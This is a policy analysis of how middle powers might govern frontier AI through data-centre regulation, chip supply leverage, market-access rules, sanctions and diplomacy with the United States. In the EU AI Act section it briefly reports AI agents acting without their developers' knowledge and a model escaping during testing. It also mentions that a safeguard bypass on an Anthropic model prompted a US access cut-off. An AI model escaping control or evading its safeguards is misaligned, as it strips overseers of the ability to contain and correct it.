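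Nscale's five working data centres have a combined capacity of just 55 MW, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*. In Britain, Microsoft abandoned the company's Loughton project because the site may not get enough power until the early 2030s (TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Anthropic is reportedly the customer for Volta's Norwegian project (Verdict's *Volta secures $10bn AI lab partnership, $5bn infrastructure programme*).

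Other hosts have similar plans. In 2025, South Korea's SK Group and Amazon announced a site of about 100 MW in Ulsan, due to be finished by 2029, and Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500 MW project in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain. American cloud companies already run many data centres in Canada and Japan, but they tend to announce how much they will spend there rather than how much electrical capacity their AI chips will have.

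It is unclear whether any of these sites will train frontier models or only run them for customers. The same chips can usually do both, and Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre covers experiments, training and customer use. An owner can change a site's purpose without changing the building, so a permit that only recorded that purpose could soon be out of date.

### Stopping one site

The Malaysian site is the best example for a calculation because it is large and already operating. Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 473 MW in April 2026. Malaysia did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, but suppose it joined a treaty and ordered the site to stop all AI work.

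Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15,700 MW of computing power. They are a reasonable stand-in for frontier capacity, since they include the largest sites it could find:

473 ÷ 15,700 = about 3 per cent

*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that these 99 sites accounted for 26 per cent of the world's AI compute in March 2026. If the Malaysian chips are about as efficient as the average, the order would stop roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's AI compute (3 per cent of 26 per cent).

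The result is approximate because the figures come from different months and the power estimates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That would put the Malaysian site between 2.2 and 4.2 per cent of the tracked total.

The order would halt any training at the site and cut off customers whose models ran there. It would not affect copies of those models in other countries. Developers regularly save their progress during long training runs, so a company with a recent copy abroad could resume training once it found enough chips elsewhere. Finding them might take months, and the 3 per cent figure greatly understates the harm to a developer that relied heavily on this one site. But Amazon's site in Indiana alone is due to grow from 1,037 MW to 1,925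 MW by 2028, an increase almost twice the size of the Malaysian site.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be about 1.3 per cent of the tracked total. At 1,000 MW, the project would be nearly as large as the Indiana site is now. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could then interrupt operations at one of the biggest AI sites in the world. No other signatory of the Call looks likely to be able to do that soon.

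### How owners and Washington could respond

A company that dislikes a host's rules can train its models in the United States instead, because training doesn't need to happen near customers and developers change sites readily. Knobloch, in *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*, reports that OpenAI paused its Stargate plans in Britain and then in Norway. It did so for commercial reasons, before most of the equipment existed. Moving would cost the owner of a finished building more, but a tenant like Microsoft could leave when its contract ended. Hosts have the most influence over the owner once the data centre is built and while the tenant has nowhere else to go.

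Some investment treaties let a foreign company seek compensation through arbitration if the host government treats it unfairly or in effect takes its property. Arbitrators normally cannot cancel the host's law, but they can award large sums. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought such a claim over Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants, and Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion in a wider settlement in 2021. Governments also win these cases. Uruguay defeated the tobacco company Philip Morris in 2016 after arguing that its cigarette packaging rules protected public health.

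American investors have this right only in some countries. South Korea, Singapore and Bahrain have agreements with the United States that allow arbitration. Norway, Finland, Japan and Britain have no such agreement, and Australia's trade deal leaves arbitration out. Canada ended arbitration for new American investments when the current North American trade agreement replaced the old one. A company may try to sue through a subsidiary in another country, as Philip Morris did when it used its Hong Kong subsidiary to sue Australia. The arbitrators rejected that claim because the company had reorganised itself when it could already foresee the dispute.

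A host can reduce the risk by passing general rules before companies build. An order closing one American site after the government promised its owner stable conditions would be much harder to defend. Companies can also sue in domestic courts. CMS reports that the Norwegian energy ministry expects to owe no compensation for valid decisions about the grid queue, except where the constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights requires it. Closing a working data centre would interfere with property far more than moving a project down the queue.

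**Chip licences.** The United States requires export licences for advanced AI chips going to some countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of G42 and Humain, on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements. Such a licence gives Washington continuing influence over a data centre in Abu Dhabi. If the security conditions limited who could enter the computer halls or see their records, an international inspector might need American permission as well as the host country's.

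Under the rules in force in late 2025, close allies such as Norway generally did not need a licence for these chips. But the US government can change its rules quickly, as it did when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. A data centre needs new chips every few years, so even a host country that controls the building, the electricity and the staff depends on American approval in the long run.

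**American access to data.** Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, including on servers abroad. The Act does not stop Norway from inspecting a data centre that Microsoft rents, but it means Norway cannot promise to keep Microsoft's records from American authorities. If Norwegian law forbade the transfer, the company could face conflicting legal obligations.

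### What a treaty would add

Members already have legal authority over their own territory. A treaty could commit them to using that authority in the same way, so that a data centre's owner could not reject Norway's conditions and get easier ones in Finland.

Norway has worried about this kind of competition. In August 2026, its previous digitalisation minister rejected a licensing scheme because she thought it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment. Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026) found that Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland already had stricter requirements. Less than three months after the rejection, her successor announced plans for a licence. By then, grid operators had received requests for more new capacity than Norway's entire power system had, so the government could risk losing some applicants.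 Competition between hosts is evidently weaker when they are all short of electricity. In October, Denmark also adopted an emergency plan that leaves most data centres with little chance of a quick grid connection, according to ServerNews.

Common rules should at least set the size of cluster that owners must register, the training runs that developers must report, and the grounds for a stop order. Members would also need to pool the reports, because a developer could otherwise split a training run between Norway and Canada and keep each part below the threshold. This would usually slow training, since large runs work best when the chips are close together, but a company might accept the delay to avoid an inspection.

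Shared inspectors would help smaller countries, which may have only a handful of qualified people. Britain and Norway took a small step towards this in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November 2026, by agreeing to explore sharing their methods for testing advanced AI and cooperating on secure data centres. The statement creates no legal rights or duties. A treaty could give a British specialist the right to enter a Norwegian data centre, and set penalties if that specialist leaked information from the owner's records.

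An AI treaty among middle powers could not cancel a member's earlier commitments to the United States. If South Korea closed an Amazon data centre because the treaty required it, Amazon could still bring a claim under the Korea-US trade agreement, since the United States would not have agreed to an exception for the AI treaty. Other members could offer to share the cost of such claims, which would make a host country more willing to act.

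### Why hosts may refuse

Norway has less to lose than most countries from regulating foreign-owned data centres strictly, because it expects little economic benefit from new ones. Foreign companies own 90 per cent of the country's data centre capacity, according to a Norwegian Technology Council study reported by ServerNews. The study also found that finished sites create very few jobs and that little of their digital revenue stays in the country.

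The UAE has made AI infrastructure a central part of its relationship with the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the Abu Dhabi campus as the product of an agreement between the two governments. Chatham House argues that the UAE gave up full technological independence in return for American models and investment, and used its money and energy to get good terms. Inspecting the site against Washington's wishes would put that bargain at risk. Iran has also threatened data centres in the region, and the UAE will not want to quarrel with the United States while it needs protection from attack.

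Governments that are still trying to attract investment may be just as reluctant. Kazakhstan, which signed the Call, is planning a "Data Center Valley" in its Pavlodar region, Qazinform reports. Britain has already lost Microsoft as a customer at Loughton because of power shortages, so its ministers may hesitate to introduce AI inspections that could give companies another reason to build elsewhere. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders could not agree on a framework for where companies should put AI compute or who should control it, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026).

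Host states might accept the rules in stages. Registration and customer lists place little burden on owners, and Norway introduced both without driving owners away. Stop orders are a much bigger threat to investors, so a treaty that demanded them from the start could lose the UAE, the signatory most likely to host a very large site.

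## What pressure could members put on companies and states outside the agreement?

Members of a middle-power AI agreement could keep out models that fail their safety requirements, withhold parts of the chip supply chain, or impose sanctions on countries that kept racing towards superintelligence. The EU already has powers to keep out unsafe models. Chip controls could slow American and Chinese AI development much more, but would badly hurt the countries that tried them. One proposal goes as far as full economic isolation and a claimed right of self-defence.

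### Access to members' markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued for market-access conditions in an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary. According to PYMNTS, they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to admit AI models only after agreed safety tests and independent audits. This would not need Washington's consent, because each government would be regulating sales on its own territory. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* argues that competition between the United States and China for markets gives countries like India extra leverage. If an American company left India, a Chinese one could take its customers.

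The EU's AI Act, the nearest working example, covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The Act adds stricter duties for the most powerful models, which it presumes to include any above its reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

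The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

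LaForge and Orr want more than the AI Act provides. Under the Act, a developer doesn't need permission to launch a model, and the Commission usually steps in after the launch. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

So far, the European Commission has mainly asked companies for information. In late August 2026, its AI Office sent two sets of formal requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright.

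Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents they had had and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

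The incidents happened during testing, and some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said it would not apply the rules during the testing phase. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Companies may well challenge this reading in court, and even if the Commission won, it could act only after the escape.

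A laboratory could also develop a very capable model, never sell it, and use it for its own AI research. Members would then have no product to block. They could partly address this by setting conditions for the company as well as the model, for example by refusing all of a developer's products unless it let auditors examine its unreleased models too. That might work on a company that needs customers in member countries, but not on a military laboratory.

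Market access gives members a fair amount of influence over how companies test their models but much less over whether they build them, because a company will accept conditions on that access only if they cost it less than leaving the market. Suppose a developer earns €50 billion a year, a quarter of it in member countries. Leaving would cost it €12.5 billion in revenue, so it would probably accept tests and audits costing a few hundred million. Suppose instead that members demanded a cap on training that let competitors overtake the company, and it lost a third of its €37.5 billion of sales elsewhere. That would also cost it €12.5 billion, so it would gain nothing by staying.

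Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the EU can enforce even its existing rules once they become a real burden. He expects developers to ask the US administration for help when a rule annoys them too much. He also thinks this kind of regulation works best when few politicians are paying attention, which is no longer true of AI. Washington has shown some willingness to retaliate over digital rules. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed such rules, from entering the United States, less than three weeks after the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million. A treaty would help a little, because Washington would have to punish many governments for the same rule.

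### The chip supply chain

Middle powers are much stronger in chipmaking than in AI development. MIRI, an American research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, points out that only a few companies make each essential part of an AI chip. The shares below are rounded industry estimates for recent years, and the last column is a rough judgement based on production times and normal inventories.

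| Place | Product | Approximate world share | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | One to two years, or months if servicing stopped too |
| Japan | Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for printing circuits | 90% | Months |
| Japan | Machines that apply and develop the coating | 90% | One to two years |
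| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | 80% | Weeks to months |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced processors | 90% | Weeks to months |

South Korea could apply pressure fastest among the likely members. Every leading AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes only about a fifth of the world's supply. If Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling it, Nvidia could finish far fewer chips once its stocks ran out. Chipmakers also cannot store years' worth of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, because it spoils. ASML's chipmaking machines last much longer, so a ban on new ones would mainly delay factories that had not yet opened.

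Even a complete cut-off of new AI chips would leave existing ones running. The world's AI compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so after one year without new chips, developers would have about 30 per cent of the compute they had expected (1 ÷ 3.3), and after two years about 9 per cent. But they would keep nearly all the compute they started with, enough to train today's best models again and keep improving their algorithms.

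Export controls have already hurt China's chip industry. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023 under pressure from the United States, which led the effort and imposed controls of its own. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips at Chinese companies. No group of middle powers has tried anything similar against the United States.

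Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. The United States can use these rules to block a Dutch sale to China, but not to force a Dutch company to supply a factory in Texas. It could still respond to a refusal by stopping production of ASML's most advanced machines, which contain a light source built in California. Chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American equipment and design software.

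Brookings expects that even a cautious middle-power effort could lead Washington to demand licences for advanced AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or restrict semiconductor imports on national security grounds. It advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

Retaliation can work quickly. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

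Pressure also gives the target a reason to find other suppliers. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running, companies looked for new suppliers, and the government paid to develop domestic ones.

Taiwan has the strongest position in the table but probably the least freedom to use it, because it relies on American support against China, which claims the island. It is not a member of the UN, and most potential members of an AI treaty don't recognise it as a state, so it would need special terms to take part. TSMC has started making advanced AI chips in Arizona, which will gradually reduce American dependence on the island.

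Targeted export controls also have a diplomatic drawback. Existing export-control regimes use rules that apply to every country and rest on shared security concerns. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that controls aimed at particular states could undermine the legitimacy of the whole system. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by basing its controls on what a country does, so that a ban on chip exports would end when the country stopped its dangerous research.

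Forethought, a research group that expects American companies to develop superintelligence, prefers a bargain in which middle powers would supply the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, and it would find this much easier to accept than an embargo. But the bargain would speed up the AI development that a restraint treaty is meant to slow.

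### A plan for economic isolation

An AI policy adviser quoted by BetaKit said that "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that middle powers therefore needed a coalition. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, sets out a design for one. Their agreement is meant to make other countries accept a separate system of inspections, which would check that nobody is building superintelligence.

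The pressure on an outside country would rise as it did more dangerous work:

1. **Trade restrictions on all non-members.** Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services.
2. **Tighter controls and targeted sanctions.** These would follow when a country crossed an early red line.
3. **Broad embargoes.** Members would stop much of their ordinary trade with the country.
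4. **Full economic isolation.** The country would lose its trade with the entire coalition.
5. **Self-defence.** In extreme cases, members would treat AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to respond with force.

The agreement would define each red line and its penalty in advance, so a government considering crossing a line would know what to expect. All members would impose the penalty together, making it harder for that government to single out one member for retaliation. The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least a fifth of the world's GDP and population.

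Amadori and his co-authors hope that competition between the superpowers would eventually help the coalition, because each would fear being the last one outside. If China joined, for instance, China and everyone else would isolate the United States. But the first superpower to join would have to stop its own work while its rival continued, so it would need to be confident that the coalition could stop the rival in time.

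MIRI's draft agreement, in the report by Scher and colleagues, has the same goal but starts with the two superpowers:

| | Amadori and co-authors | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Middle powers | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Limit on training | Taken from a separate verification agreement | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² |
| Control of chips | Export controls on non-members | Monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, and export controls |
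| Last resort | Force, claimed as self-defence | Seizing, disabling or destroying the hardware |

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country overtook them. They therefore want worldwide enforcement, with an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China.

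Both drafts ban or restrict imports of AI services from outsiders and deny those outsiders chips. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI hardware. MIRI's draft would also reward new members with supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters. A coalition of middle powers, by contrast, would have few such clusters to offer, and most of the chips would already belong to the countries it most needed to keep them from.

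MIRI's *Summary* presents sanctions and inspections as a way to avoid military conflict, because a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might otherwise attack first. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. It is at least as lacking for the middle-power version, whose members would have to confront the superpowers instead of following them.

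### Are the threats lawful and believable?

The legal case for the economic penalties is fairly strong. A country can normally refuse to trade with another unless it has promised to trade. World Trade Organization rules restrict trade bans but make exceptions for human health and essential security interests. If a penalty did break a promise to the United States, members could not easily justify it as a response to an American violation, because the United States would have broken no obligation by letting a company train a model.

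The claim of self-defence is much weaker. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments that accept a right to act earlier usually require an imminent attack and no other way to stop it. Training an AI model is not an attack, and nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce a dangerous system. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

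Members could not solve this by writing a new right into their treaty, because the treaty would not bind outsiders and Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements. Amadori and his co-authors argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons because the first country to automate AI research could gain a lead that only grows, leaving its rivals no time to respond after an attack. If they are right about the technology, this is a serious reason to change the law, but it does not mean the law has already changed.

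The economic costs would also be very uneven. Canada sent roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, while about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc went there. A broad embargo could therefore cause a deep recession in Canada and a more manageable one in much of Europe. South Korea would lose some of its best memory chip customers. If the embargo covered American AI services, all members would lose access to them, and many also use American cloud companies for ordinary computing.

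Washington could exploit these differences by offering one country an exemption. Leicht calls the plan an all-in strategy that gives members no way out and rewards anyone who defects. Amadori conceded the point in an online reply to another critic, saying he and his co-authors had not had time to deal with defection in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. But those penalties would have to outweigh whatever the United States could offer, and they might deter cautious governments from joining.

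He thought conviction mattered more, because a government that expected superintelligence to end its existence as an independent state, even in the best case, would be hard to tempt with a trade deal. This is plausible, but few governments have said anything like it. The Call for Control makes only modest requests, which suggests that its signatories are worried but still expect to live with frontier AI.

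Military threats are the least believable form of pressure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews a theory by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers will stop each other's superintelligence projects with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Most middle powers could not do this to the United States without inviting a much stronger response. In an earlier paper, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Amadori's own group doubted that a middle power with nuclear weapons could use them to deter AI development, because any nuclear red line would be vague and would leave no smaller step to take first. In the same paper, the group also expected that denying chips would only delay the superpowers, which could probably build their own supply chains within a few years.

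*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, which makes a similar proposal for France, Britain and the EU, recommends ambiguous thresholds. Ambiguity would make it harder for a developer to work just below a limit, but also harder for dozens of governments to agree that someone had crossed it. Ambiguous thresholds are therefore poorly suited to automatic penalties that all members impose at once.

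Amadori and his co-authors admit that timing is also a problem. Early on, diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough. But once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, it might accept enormous temporary losses for the chance of total victory, and even full isolation could fail to stop it. Amadori replied to his critic that economic measures might still slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. His plan would require the least sacrifice early, when governments have the least evidence of danger. By the time the evidence could persuade most of them, they might have to rely on the threats that nobody believes.

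### Trade measures that worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of using trade restrictions to get other countries to join. Its purpose was to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

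South Korea made CFCs and exported goods that used them. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, partly because it risked losing those exports. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the rules to avoid the restrictions on trade with nonmembers. By 2009, every UN member state had ratified the treaty, and members had rarely needed to impose the restrictions they had threatened.

The measures worked largely because the biggest producers and consumers of CFCs, including the United States, were in the treaty from the start. A country that stayed out lost access to most of the world market, while members lost little by refusing to trade with it. The import ban also protected members' companies from foreign competitors that still used cheap CFCs. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

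A middle-power AI treaty would start from the opposite position, with the main producers outside it and members refusing products that they want and cannot replace. Governments would also find it harder to keep these products out, since customers can use a model over the internet or download an open one.

Restricting ordinary goods made with the help of AI would be harder still. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed that an international organisation certify countries for their AI oversight. Certified countries could then refuse goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a comparable ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible, because inspectors could rarely tell from a circuit board whether a factory had cleaned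 it with CFCs. Inspectors would have the same difficulty telling whether a spreadsheet or a car had been designed with a prohibited model.

The most useful provision in an AI treaty may be an exemption from trade restrictions for outsiders that follow its rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, members could keep trading with a non-party if they found that it complied with the protocol's rules. An AI treaty could extend this to companies, so that OpenAI could keep selling in Japan or Canada by passing the agreed audits, even if the United States never joined.

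## How far could allies of the United States go against its wishes?

Japan, Canada and most other likely members of an AI agreement are American allies. If they imposed audits or trade restrictions on American companies, they would be confronting a government they rely on for military protection, trade, chips, cloud services and access to the best AI models. Allies have gone against American wishes many times, but seldom when they thought they would lose American protection as a result.

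### Military protection

The clearest precedent is a letter that the United States sent to NATO members on 17 October 2016, ten days before a UN committee voted on whether to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. The United States asked them to vote no rather than abstain, and to stay out of the negotiations if they began anyway. It argued that a ban could prevent allies from taking part in nuclear planning and hinder the movement of American ships and aircraft.

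The committee approved the negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The Netherlands abstained, and every other NATO member voted against, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia. The letter probably changed few of these votes, since most of the governments already opposed a ban, but it made the choice harder for any that were wavering.

Sweden is a better test of American pressure, because it was outside NATO and voted for the treaty text in July 2017. That year the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart that signing could harm military cooperation. In 2019 Sweden announced it would not sign. A government inquiry had also advised against signing, so the warning may not have been the deciding factor.

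An AI treaty could face the same objection if Washington could argue that the treaty interfered with the common defence. Safety tests for commercial chatbots would hardly interfere with it, but inspections of a data centre that also serves American forces might.

### Trade

On 30 June 2025, Canada was due to start collecting a 3 per cent tax on large digital companies' Canadian revenue. Donald Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June because of the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. The talks resumed, but Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent in August and ended the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

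Other governments made concessions over digital rules that year. India abolished its levy on online advertising. The EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to introduce network fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. South Korea promised that its rules on platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. Britain kept its digital services tax, and partly for that reason the United States suspended a technology agreement with it in December.

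The EU has conceded more on the timing of its AI law than on its content. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a delay European companies had also asked for. But in July 2026 a Commission spokesman said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, and soon began using them.

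EU membership also protects individual countries from trade retaliation. When Spain refused in June 2025 to accept NATO's new target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence, Trump said he would make it pay twice as much on trade. That is difficult because the EU negotiates tariffs for all its members. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Norway and Britain do not have this protection.

### Chips and cloud services

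In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 close allies almost unlimited access to American AI chips and capped sales to most other countries. Poland and the three Baltic states were among those facing caps, even though they belong to NATO. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before the caps took effect. But in August, Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

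No ally appears to have lost chips over its digital rules. But these two episodes came within eight months of each other, under presidents from different parties, so a change of government in Washington would not remove the risk. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court have shown how quickly people can lose American cloud and payment services.

Allies could retaliate by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips. Anton Leicht doubts that such risks restrain Washington. He said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

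### The model cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still complied, and switched both models off for everyone.

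The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Évian, France. Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington because the technology "should be available for all countries" (The National, 2026). These leaders wanted more access to frontier models, whereas campaigners for an AI treaty want governments to restrain those models.

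Delegates at the summit discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the restricted models. According to unnamed diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), they raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner, and the partners could have been countries or companies. The leaders' joint statement instead ordered studies of how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

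The United States eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland describe a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic would help officials draw up standards for its later releases (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

American officials seem to have acted because of a security problem, and there is no sign that they meant to punish allies. But the order treated a German bank the same way as a Russian one. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, wrote in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the order "brands allies as adversaries" and would encourage them to build their own AI. He counts 46 countries already putting public money into such projects.

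### How access can reward alignment

Developers now often release their most capable models to a small group first. A bank or security agency in that group can look for weaknesses in its own software before attackers get the same tools. If the US government chooses who is in the group, it can favour countries whose policies it likes without announcing a penalty for the others.

The US government already has some control over early access to new AI models. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model at first to partners that the Trump administration had approved. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, cites two people who said the government had begun choosing which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that it approves releases.

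The US government has not explained its rules clearly. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies were unsure how to join a "trusted partner" programme. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration had still not published its framework for new models, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

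Secrecy could make this form of pressure more effective. If a government doesn't know why its banks are still waiting for access to a model, it may drop a proposed AI rule as a precaution. But there is no documented case of an ally losing access to a model because of its AI policy, and the EU's talks with Anthropic about Mythos continued while the EU refused to discuss changing its laws.

Chatham House argues that aligning with a superpower can bring a country advanced technology quickly, but that the country may have to adopt the superpower's standards and has few options if the superpower changes its mind. The June order weakened the American offer because it cut off close partners without consulting them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help decide such controls so that they do not have to accept "something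 that gets imposed".

### Pax Silica

The United States also offers allies a place in Pax Silica, its coalition for securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel joined as founders in December 2025. By August 2026 the coalition's declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026). The EU signed on 25 June, during the Anthropic cut-off (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

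That same week, nearly three dozen countries signed a second declaration, which favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is probably the AI Opportunity Statement, which has 35 signatories by ITIF's count.

On 15 November, ten countries agreed to set up working groups: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes groups on subjects including supply chains, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence". Press Trust of India's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains that this is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

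Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both this text and the Call for Control. Governments can do that as long as neither text is binding. A treaty that required members to withhold chips from the United States would be harder for Japan and South Korea to sign, because they would be promising to cut the supply chain that they are helping Washington to secure.

### How the main candidates compare

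All of these countries depend heavily on American chips and models. They differ more in how much they need American protection and customers. The export shares below are rounded.

| State | Military dependence | Goods exports going to the United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Large American bases; nuclear protection | 20% |
| South Korea | Large American bases; nuclear protection | 19% |
| Canada | Joint air defence; NATO | 75% |
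| Norway | NATO; American access to bases | 3% |
| Finland | NATO; American access to bases | 10% |
| Germany | Large American bases; NATO | 10% |
| France | NATO, but its own nuclear weapons | 8% |
| Britain | NATO; its own nuclear warheads on American-built missiles | 16% |

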